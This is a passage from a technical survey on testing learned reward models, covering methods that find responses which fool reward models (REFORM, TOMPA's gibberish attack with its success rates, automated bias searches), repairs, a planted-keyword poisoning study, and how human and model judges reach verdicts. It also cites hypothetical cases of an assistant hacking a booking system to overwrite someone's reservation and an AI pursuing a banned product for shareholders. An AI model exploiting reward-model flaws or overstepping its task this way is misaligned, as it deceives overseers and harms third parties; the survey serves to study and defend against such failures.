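Suppose a designer thinks that a vase penalty of 8 and no penalty at all are equally likely, and the robot may plan two routes. If it picks the display room with probability $p$ and the corridor otherwise, the objective is

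$$\tfrac12\cdot 6(1-p^2)+\tfrac12\left[8-2(1-p)^2\right],$$

which is highest at $p=1/4$. The robot would therefore sometimes show the tester the route that breaks the vase, but only because the designer had already allowed for a reward with a vase penalty and one without. The method looks for behaviour that is good under at least one plausible reward. It has no reason to produce mediocre behaviour, or to explore a fault that all the plausible rewards share.

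Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, come closer to testing a learned reward. They learn a reward from demonstrations of simulated robots walking and train many policies on it, with a bonus for behaviour that reaches an empty cell in the archive. However, they use the true reward to decide which policy to keep in each cell, so that errors in the learned reward do not accumulate in the archive. This is sensible if the aim is to collect good ways of walking, but it removes evidence a tester needs, because a policy with a high learned return and a low true return is discarded in favour of one with a higher true return. The same set-up could serve as a test if the tester recorded both returns for every policy and kept the policy with the largest gap between them in each cell.

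## Finding responses that mislead a language reward model

Testing a language reward model requires no simulator, because the behaviour is text. A tester can write a response, score it, change a word and score it again. But there are too many possible responses to try them all, so the tester needs a way to find the ones with wrong scores.

Unfamiliar responses seem to cause more errors than unfamiliar prompts. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested an older reward model on summaries of English texts. The model picked the better summary 72.3% of the time. Translating only the original texts into French, Spanish or German lowered its accuracy to 70.3%, while translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%.

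Some search methods return single responses that the reward model scores wrongly, which a developer can add to the training data. Others return a description of something the reward model wrongly favours, such as "triple spaces between words". A description takes more work to obtain, but the developer can use it to check other responses for the same feature.

### Letting the reward model choose the words

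A failing response is only useful if it is clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model scores it as the opposite. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM that aims for both. To find a bad response with a high score, it works as follows:

1. Swap the labels in a set of human preferences and train a language model on the result, so that it tends to write bad answers.
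2. Give this model a prompt and list the $k$ most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Add each candidate token $t$ to the response so far, $y_{<i}$, and keep the one with the highest value of $r(x,y_{<i},t)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{bad}}(t\mid x,y_{<i})$.
4. Repeat until the response is complete.

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ is the probability under the badly behaved language model, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search favours natural wording. The method finds a good response with a low score by using a language model trained on the original labels and picking tokens that lower the reward. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for partial responses are only rough estimates.

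The search starts from a human comparison of a good response $y_+$ and a bad one $y_-$. A new response counts as a failure if it is good but scores below $y_-$, or bad but scores above $y_+$.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models built from Mistral 7B, with two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with random edits and with a language model that edits listed attributes of a response. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check whether the new responses were still clearly good or bad. REFORM found more good responses with low scores than either baseline, but it did not beat both baselines at finding bad responses with high scores.

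However, these reward models were weak. They ranked only 63.3% and 68.8% of ordinary test pairs correctly, so the search had many errors to find. The results don't show how well the search would do against a stronger reward model.

### Gibberish with high scores

The term in REFORM that favours natural wording keeps its search close to readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. Its method, TOMPA, trains a language model to write responses but translates each one into gibberish before the reward model scores it.

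The translation is a fixed table that replaces every token with another. One version shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other replaces each token with the one that has the same number in a different model's vocabulary. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write text that translates into gibberish the reward model scores highly. The method needs only the scores, so it also works on a reward model whose internals are secret.

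Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if the response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They attacked two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built from a Llama language model and the other from a Qwen model. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

| Responses | Llama version: mean score | Success | Qwen version: mean score | Success |
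|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models don't reward all strange text. Shuffling alone didn't produce high scores either, since the Llama version gave shuffled responses an average of −18.15 before training. The successful responses mostly repeated fragments of several languages and program code, and no reader would mistake them for answers.

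Length also mattered. With the other vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses to the Llama version scored well below GPT-5's answers, but the next 256 tokens raised the average score from about 7 to more than 30. A tester who tried only short gibberish could have missed the problem.

These failures are less urgent than readable ones if the reward model will only be used to train a chatbot. A chatbot starts out writing ordinary language, and developers usually add a penalty, which Zhang and colleagues left out, to keep it close to its starting point. The failures matter more if strangers can submit text for the reward model to score, for example when it filters training data from the web.

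Zhang and colleagues point to Adv-RM as a way to find readable exploits. This 2025 method trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly but other reward models don't. Like ReQueST's search for disagreement, it can't find an error that all the reward models share.

### From failing responses to a description of the bias

A thousand failing responses may all have the same cause, and somebody still has to work out what it is. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate this step. Their search looks for features of a response that raise its reward but make it worse according to a judge, in this case the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It runs separately for each topic:

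1. **Propose.** Six language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees the answers and scores, and lists features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it doesn't simply list the well-known ones.
2. **Rewrite.** A language model adds one feature to each response and changes as little else as possible.
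3. **Compare.** The reward model scores the versions with and without the feature, and the judge picks the better one.
4. **Select and mutate.** The search keeps the features with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge. A language model suggests four variations of each, and the search returns to step 2.
5. **Validate.** After several rounds, the researchers test the surviving features on new prompts, with rewriting models from three different companies.

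For a feature $A$, the two measurements are

$$R(A)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_{\text{with}})-r(x,y_{\text{without}})\big],\qquad J(A)=P(\text{judge prefers } y_{\text{with}}),$$

where a tie counts as half a win. The feature is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that TOMPA also fooled. Seven of the 20 topics produced a total of 17 candidates. In a final evaluation on unseen prompts, 10 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge.

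The most surprising discovery was that the reward model often favours triple spaces between words. This emerged during a search on requests for the assistant's opinion on politics, starting from a single typo in one of the sampled answers.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
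| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalised the first two features, so a search without mutation would have stopped there. The bias also appeared in many but not all other conversational topics.

Another candidate came from questions about plausible events that never happened. It was to add a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. Wang and colleagues suspected a wider problem and wrote their own description, which covered specific false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs. A description from the search may therefore cover only part of a bias, so a broader version is worth testing by hand.

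Some of the other candidates need a further control. Many of the original responses in the published examples are one-line refusals, and the rewriting model added a sentence to them. The reward may have risen because the answer was less curt, regardless of what the new sentence said. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this, much as Shihab and Afrin's plain padding did for chains of reasoning. Triple spaces don't need this control because they leave the words unchanged.

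### How many biases does the search miss?

Planting a known bias shows whether a search can find it, as in the auditing game. Wang and colleagues planted biases towards opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings and using lists, by adding a fixed amount $b$ to the reward of responses with the feature. They used a copy of the same reward model as the judge and subtracted $b$ from its scores for those responses. They also added random noise to both sets of scores to stand in for everything else that affects a score.

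The test covered only the first step, in which a language model proposes features. The model often proposed the planted feature even when noise almost obscured it. It did best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many didn't, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it.

This probably overstates how well the search would find an unfamiliar bias. If the language model proposes "starts with Sure" when the scores contain almost no sign of that bias, the proposal may come from general knowledge about chatbots. The model would be less likely to propose triple spaces this way. The estimates are also rough, because each condition had only ten trials. A harder test would plant an odd feature that rarely occurs in the samples and run the whole search.

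Mutation could help with rare features, because it can reach ones that no sampled response contains. Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 descriptions. One used five rounds with four variations per feature, another used three rounds with eight, and the third tested all 320 at once. To reward both strength and variety, they scored the results by

$$\text{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big),$$

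where the biases run from strongest to weakest and $e_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of description $i$. A near-copy of a stronger bias adds almost nothing.

The five-round search did best and the single-round search worst. Each ran only once per topic, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. There are too many possible descriptions of a response to list, unlike the 25 cells in Shihab and Afrin's test, so learning from earlier attempts should help more here.

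### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues' search has to start again for each topic. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model that can explain new scores straight away. Given two responses to a prompt, the model describes features that might explain why one scored higher. They first train it to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then improve it with feedback from the reward model.

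To get this feedback, another language model adds the suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls. Further training makes explanations that pass more likely and the others less likely.

With the reward model FsfairX as the target, 48.4% of the best version's explanations passed both tests, compared with 32.3% before the feedback and 35.6% for GPT-4o. The feedback helps, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, so a tester should treat each one as a suggestion to check.

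He and colleagues then used 50 pairs of responses to look for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering, they identified six features that could raise a score without improving the answer:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- restating details from the user's message
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- unusually firm wording
- precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

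### Turning a reward model into a grading guide

OpenAI's ARGO describes everything a reward model favours, good or bad, in a single *rubric*, or written grading guide. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, look for the rubric that makes a language model judge agree most closely with the reward model:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

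A language model writes many rubrics, and the judge uses each one to compare responses. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that brought the judge's choices closer to the reward model's. The instructions for the next round also include the results of earlier attempts.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. The first was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric put concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy and favoured confident answers that accept the user's assumptions. The second was trained on the preferences of experts on OpenAI's policies. Its rubric favoured short, exact answers and penalised invented details. The two groups had seen different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not explain the whole difference between the rubrics.

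A third reward model scored web pages by appearance. Its rubric gave layout more weight than working controls, and the model did score a good-looking page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one. A developer who reads such a rubric might add a separate test for the buttons before training.

The judge and the reward model based on ordinary users agreed on about 76% of new comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The remaining quarter could easily include a rare exploit. Agreement also doesn't prove that the rubric correctly explains the reward model's preferences. If confident answers in the data were usually better in other ways too, a rubric that rewards confidence would agree with a reward model that ignores it. Adding confidence to answers and removing it, as RewardExplainer does, would show whether the reward model responds to it.

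### Biases that persist in current reward models

Even recent reward models have some well-known biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could change how an answer was written without changing whether it was correct.

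| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer sounded unsure |
| Position of the answer | Accuracy varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
| Agreement with the user | When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases |
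| Writing style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average but 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

The length result shows that a correction can go too far. The developers of the newer models had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A tester who checks only for a bias toward long answers would miss this.

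The results for agreement cover only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so an inability to answer them can't explain the errors. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest error rate, 24%. DeBERTa had the highest, and AllenAI's model was close to it at 58%.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple correction that requires no retraining. They take the reward model's internal activity for texts with and without a feature, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the activity $h$ for any new response before the model computes its score:

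$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the score no longer depends on anything along that direction. The correction reduced the length and uncertainty biases in all five models and the position bias in three of them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, with all three corrections together.

The correction didn't work for agreement with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones, or caused other problems. The strength of the correction also matters. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence levels a reward model favoured and whether the answers were correct. Correcting at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Developers therefore have to test a correction on the model they intend to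 correct.

### Does a repair protect against new failures?

A reward model can learn to reject the failures in its new training data and still give high scores to others. Shihab and Afrin's repair worked on new problems, but their exploits all came from one type of edit. Testing the repaired model on other kinds of failure would be a better check.

Pathmanathan and Huang used REFORM to repair a reward model. They took the 5% of training pairs that the model had ranked most confidently and searched for versions of both responses that it misjudged. They added these to the dataset, making it about 10% larger, and retrained the model from scratch. They then tested it on edits that the search had not used, such as adding needless length or repeating and misspelling harmful words. Robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45%, although the retrained model did slightly worse when harmful words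 were in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than two percentage points.

Any extra training could make a reward model more robust, so He and colleagues included a control. In one condition, they fine-tuned each reward model on pairs in which the worse response had gained one of the suspected features. In the control, they used the same number of ordinary preference pairs. The table shows accuracy on two separate tests of susceptibility to bias and reward hacking.

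| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork, 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

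The targeted pairs always did best, so the repair carries over to some extent. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement in all three models, so without this control the repair would have looked much more effective than it was. The Skywork model gained only about one point on each test, which suggests that a modern reward model with careful training data has less to gain from this kind of repair.

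The search for misleading responses can also continue while the reward model is being trained. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train two models against each other. A generator changes a correct step in a mathematical solution, and the process reward model classifies the new step as correct or incorrect. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier generators, so that it keeps detecting earlier kinds of errors.

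Juneja and colleagues then used the reward model to guide other language models through mathematics problems. The models' accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike the training data. This is good evidence that the reward model learned something general about errors, but it doesn't show that the reward model is hard to fool. A new generator trained against the finished version might still succeed. Freezing the reward model and training such a generator would test this, much as a relearner tests a reward in a simulator.

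### A keyword that comes with better answers

Some training methods are meant to make reward models ignore irrelevant features. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested three of these methods (InfoRM, WARM and RRM) by planting an irrelevant keyword in the training data.

They first trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained a certain phrase, about half of its answers were good and included the word "AI", and the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. Even so, only the better answer contained the keyword in 41% of the resulting training pairs, while only the worse one did in 0.12%.

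An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour answers with the keyword. On new pairs of similar answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. When Hahm and colleagues trained the language model on this reward, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 19% to 100%.

The three robust methods didn't solve the problem. All of them gave higher rewards to answers with the keyword, though some of the difference may be because those answers were better. With WARM, the keyword again ended up in every answer. It appeared in only 59% of answers with InfoRM and 67% with RRM, but those answers also improved much less. They won 64% and 70% of comparisons against the original language model's answers, while answers trained with WARM won more than 90%.

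The problem comes mostly from the data, where the keyword and quality nearly always occur together, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Hahm and colleagues created this link on purpose, and it is unclear how often such a strong link arises by accident. But the link doesn't have to be present in much of the data. When they added pairs with this link to an ordinary dataset, 5% was enough to make best-of-n selection favour the keyword.

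An unbiased reward model isn't a complete defence either. Four independent reward models gave higher scores to answers without the keyword when the answers were otherwise similar. Best-of-n selection with these models still made the keyword more common, because the good answers contained it. The language model itself has to learn to write good answers without the keyword.

To repair the reward model, a developer can add pairs in which the worse answer contains the keyword and the better one doesn't, as in He and colleagues' targeted pairs. But the developer first has to suspect the keyword. A search that adds and removes features can give them reason to, even when accuracy on held-out comparisons looks fine.

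## Deciding what the right reward is for unfamiliar behaviour

A learned reward that favours triple spaces between words counts as biased only because a language model judge preferred the same answers without them. Other searches for faults also depend on a judgement like this. A search can find a strange route or answer, and the learned reward will score it, but someone must decide what the behaviour deserves before we can call that score wrong.

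### Sources of verdicts

| Source | Cost | What it can judge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known true reward | Almost nothing per behaviour | Behaviour in a domain the experimenter built | Leaves out what its designer forgot |
| Automatic checker | Expert work for every new task, then almost nothing | Tasks with a result that a program can inspect | Rejects successes its author did not foresee |
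| People | High for every behaviour | Anything they can understand | Misread what happened, or overlook other options |
| Language model judge | Low for every behaviour | Text and screenshots | Misses side effects and contradicts itself |

The true reward is the best source where it exists. Outside experiments, the substitute that takes the least effort is a checker, a program that inspects the result of a task, such as whether an agent posted the right comment under the right advertisement. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers with expert reviews of 1,302 recordings of AI agents using websites. When a checker reported success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A checker may, for example, fail an agent that finds a different advertisement that suits the user just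 as well. Using a checker can therefore favour the expected behaviour in a test that was meant to cover other behaviour too.

Language model judges are more flexible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested them on 931 recordings of agents operating Android apps. Across six judging methods and five underlying models, the judges agreed with the human verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. Elaborate methods were not worth the extra money. With GPT-5-mini, a judge that just looked at up to 48 screenshots was right 90.8% of the time and used 3,500 tokens per recording, while a more complicated method was right 90.6% of the time and used 21,900. On one set of tasks, though, the built-in checker was right 94.6% of the time and beat the simple judge.

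The kind of error the judges made depended on the underlying model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at recordings that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such recordings were successes that the judges rejected, in nine cases because the success looked unfamiliar. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted. Accepting failures is the worse error when searching for loopholes, because it hides them, whereas a wrongly rejected success only causes a false alarm, which a person can check. When searching for good behaviour that scores too low, rejecting successes is worse, because it hides that behaviour.

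A judge that recognises success may still be poor at noticing damage. Lù and colleagues also asked judges whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that might have side effects, such as buying products nobody wanted. Only about 7% of the cases GPT-4o mini flagged were real, and it missed between 24% and 68% of the real cases, depending on the input it was given. Newer models probably do better than this small one from 2024, but a tester who cares about side effects such as broken vases should measure the judge's accuracy on side effects separately.

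### What people believe the agent did

People can judge the widest range of behaviour, but they judge what they think happened. In Dragan's example, an assistant that has to book a table at a full restaurant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to interpret such feedback using a model of the person's beliefs. They describe behaviour by its features, such as the number of steps or broken vases. For a trajectory $\tau$, $\lambda(\tau)$ lists the features it really has. When the person sees an observation $o$ of it, $\epsilon(o)$ lists the features they believe it has. If $w$ is what each feature is worth to the person, the true return and the person's rating are

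$$G(\tau)=\lambda(\tau)\cdot w,\qquad G_O(o)=\epsilon(o)\cdot w.$$

Ordinary reward learning treats the rating as a judgement of the real features. Lang and Forré instead infer $w$ from the ratings and the believed features, then apply $w$ to the real features.

Suppose the owner of the house rates three trips while watching from the hall, where the display room is out of sight. The features are, in order, reaching the goal, steps and broken vases.

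| Trip | Real features | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | 6 |
| Long way round | (1, 6, 0) | (1, 6, 0) | 4 |
| Display room | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 8 |

A learner that matches the ratings to the real features infers that the goal is worth 10, a step −1 and a broken vase 0. If it uses the features the owner believed were present, it infers the same values for the goal and the steps but nothing about broken vases, because the owner never thought one had broken. That is already an improvement, since the value of a broken vase is now left unknown instead of being set to 0.

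One more clip is enough to determine the value of a broken vase. If the robot takes a single step and knocks over a vase in plain view, the owner believes (0, 1, 1) and gives a rating of −9, so a broken vase must be worth −8. The learner can then calculate that the correct reward for the display room trip is 10 − 2 − 8 = 0, although the owner rated it 8 and may still think it was fine. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a code reviewer overlooks a security flaw in one program but notices it in another.

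They prove that the ratings determine the true return if the real features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature lists that the person believed at some point. Here, the display room's (1, 2, 1) is 2.5 times the corridor's list, minus 1.5 times the list for the long way round, plus the list for the new clip. The same weighted sum of the ratings gives the display room's true return, 2.5 × 6 − 1.5 × 4 − 9 = 0. In practice, people don't have to understand every clip, but they have to notice each kind of damage at least some of the time. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings, for example if the tester knows that the person doesn't care whether a scene is mirrored.

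Deciding the right reward is difficult because somebody has to know what the person believed. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of those beliefs is enough if it can express every combination of values and ratings that the exact model can, and if the ratings then leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a large language model, perhaps by telling it to think like a typical human evaluator. This suggestion is speculative, and they report no experiments. The theory assumes that people give exact numbers and that the values of features add up.

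A tester can often get much of this information by asking. If labellers say what happened before they rate how good it was, the tester can see that the owner missed the vase.

### The options people know about

People also choose among the options they think exist. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

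The set of options someone considers is their *choice set*, $C$. Freedman and colleagues use a standard model in which a person chooses option $c$ with probability

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}},$$

where $r_\theta$ is a possible reward and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. The sum in the denominator covers every option in $C$, so a wrong choice set changes what the robot learns from the same choice.

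Suppose the owner has forgotten the corridor (4 steps) and knows only the long way round (6 steps) and a path through the garden (10 steps). They demonstrate the long way round. Before the demonstration, the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner's reward for each step is $-1$ or $+1$, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Options the robot thinks the owner considered | Probability that the owner likes walking |
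|---|---|
| Long way round and garden (correct) | 2% |
| Corridor, long way round and garden | 13% |
| Corridor and long way round | 88% |

In the last row, the owner seems to have picked the longest route available, so the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Including the garden prevents this, even though the robot is still wrong about the corridor.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mismatches with simulated people on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. They measured regret relative to a robot given the person's real choice set, so a negative value means the mistake happened to help.

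| Does the person know the best option? | Choice set the robot assumes | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly different | 2.059 |

The most harmful mismatch by far is in the last row, where the person doesn't know the best option and also considers options that the robot leaves out. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. They chose most of the sets at random, though, and real people's blind spots may follow a different pattern. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava.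 The regret in that test was 0.666.

Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this problem because the labeller chooses only between the two clips on the screen. Demonstrations still have it, and ratings of single clips probably do too, since a labeller may rate a long route "good" only because they can't think of a better one. Showing labellers the main alternatives first should help.

### When people have no settled preference

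Some behaviour is so strange that even a well-informed person doesn't know what they want. Charlie Steiner and Stuart Armstrong, who both write about how AI could learn human values, disagree about how to handle these cases.

In *Goodhart*, Steiner argues that the notion of human preferences breaks down in odd situations where different models of our preferences contradict each other, and that there is no hidden paradise to find there. He therefore looks for methods that are cautious about taking the world into unfamiliar territory. If he is right, a learned reward can't be wrong about how good such a situation is, so it would be unfair to mark its score as an error, and the fair test is whether the agent avoids the situation.

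Armstrong replies, in effect, that a powerful agent can't avoid unfamiliar situations. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines an AI that runs a company for its shareholders' benefit and makes half-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the teddies and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones left and gain status from them, as the AI had planned. Armstrong expects most readers to want more time and information before judging this. Even a harmless plan could lead to such a case, for example if the company hires someone who spends their salary on making the teddies. A superintelligent AI would foresee this and have to decide whether preventing it was worthwhile.

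Stuart Armstrong describes our values in unfamiliar situations as under-defined but not undefined. People usually extend their values to new situations without disastrous results, although how they do so may depend on which analogy they think of first. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places unfamiliar cases on a continuum. At one end, a car in a new colour is obviously still a car, while at the other it isn't clear what to do.

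The continuum is a good reason not to exclude strange cases altogether, because any cutoff could easily exclude the hardest fair cases too. But Steiner's point is also reasonable. Asking people to rate the teddies from 1 to 10 and averaging the answers would produce a precise number that represents nobody's considered view. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenging the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

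One test doesn't require an exact verdict. If people are undecided about a behaviour, the learned reward shouldn't score it above everything they clearly approve of. Such a score would, for Steiner, draw the agent into the situations it should avoid and, for Armstrong, mean that the agent had settled a question that people haven't.

How much effort these cases deserve depends on the agent. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith takes seriously the related worry that strange motives could lead powerful AIs to behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations, but he is less worried about AIs of intermediate capability. For a household robot, a high realism weight in ReQueST will keep most such cases out of the test, with little loss. The test for a system that can invent new products needs to include some of these cases.

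### Checking the verdicts

Several people should judge each behaviour. In the Android study, two to four graduate students judged each recording, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be right about 94% of the time and a majority of three about 99%. Agreement is good evidence that the labellers were careful, but they could still all have missed the same thing. If none of them can see into the display room, for example, a hundred labellers will agree that the trip was fine.

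Labellers also need a way to say they are unsure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how forcing a choice can distort the comparison between people and an LLM judge. Suppose 30% of people think an answer is clearly harmful, 40% think it clearly isn't, and 30% find both verdicts reasonable. If everyone in the last group chooses "not harmful", 30% of people call the answer harmful. A judge with the same three-way split might instead choose "harmful" in the undecided cases. It would then call the answer harmful 60% of the time and look inaccurate, even though its underlying assessments match people's.

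Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people mark every verdict they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option for cases where both verdicts are reasonable. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the more flexible method.

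People judging a clip should be able to answer "I can't tell what happened" separately from "maybe". If the clip is too blurred to make out, they need a better one. "Maybe" is a useful answer when they understand what happened with the teddies and are still undecided.

Matched controls help explain a surprising rating. A tester can show labellers two clips of the same trip through the display room, one in which the vase breaks and one in which it doesn't. If they rate both clips the same, they either missed the break or don't care about it, and asking them what they saw will show which. If the clips come from a learned simulator, it also helps to show some ordinary trips in both real and simulated form. A lower rating for the simulated version would mean that people are reacting to the poor picture quality.

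A language model judge should rate the same behaviour more than once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, when judges rated a response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Testers can also combine several judging methods and choose how many must vote for success, depending on whether they would rather accept more false successes or miss more real ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six methods based on GPT-5-mini. When they required at least three votes, 90.0% of the runs they accepted were real successes, and they caught 93.3% of all real successes. When they required five, 95.1% of accepted runs were real successes, but they caught only 67.4% of them all.

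Six methods that use the same model are hardly independent, so it is better to add a judge from another developer. The judges will still make some of the same errors. GPT-5-mini's 48 stubborn errors and Qwen's 78 had 22 recordings in common, when chance would produce about four. A person should therefore check every case where the judges disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

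## How much trust the test results justify

Suppose a tester draws 300 responses at random from a language model, and careful judges find no serious error in the reward model's scores. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ independent responses is $(1-p)^N$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result is

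$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If none of 300 responses fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

Responses have to be independent to count as separate observations. Shihab and Afrin scored 45 edited versions of each of 107 solutions, but versions of the same solution tend to fail together, so the test has much closer to 107 independent observations than 4,815. They therefore resampled whole problems to calculate their uncertainty. About 17% of problems had an exploit, with an interval from 10.3% to 24.3%.

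The judges also have to notice the failures. The small model that Lù and colleagues used as a judge missed up to 68% of harmful side effects. If a judge that missed 68% of failures found none in 300 responses, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3%, not 1%.

### From random samples to selected ones

The 1% limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from, and optimising the reward changes that distribution. If 1% of responses are bad and outscore all the others, best-of-$n$ selection picks a bad one whenever the group contains at least one. For $n=16$ this happens 15% of the time, and for $n=256$ it happens

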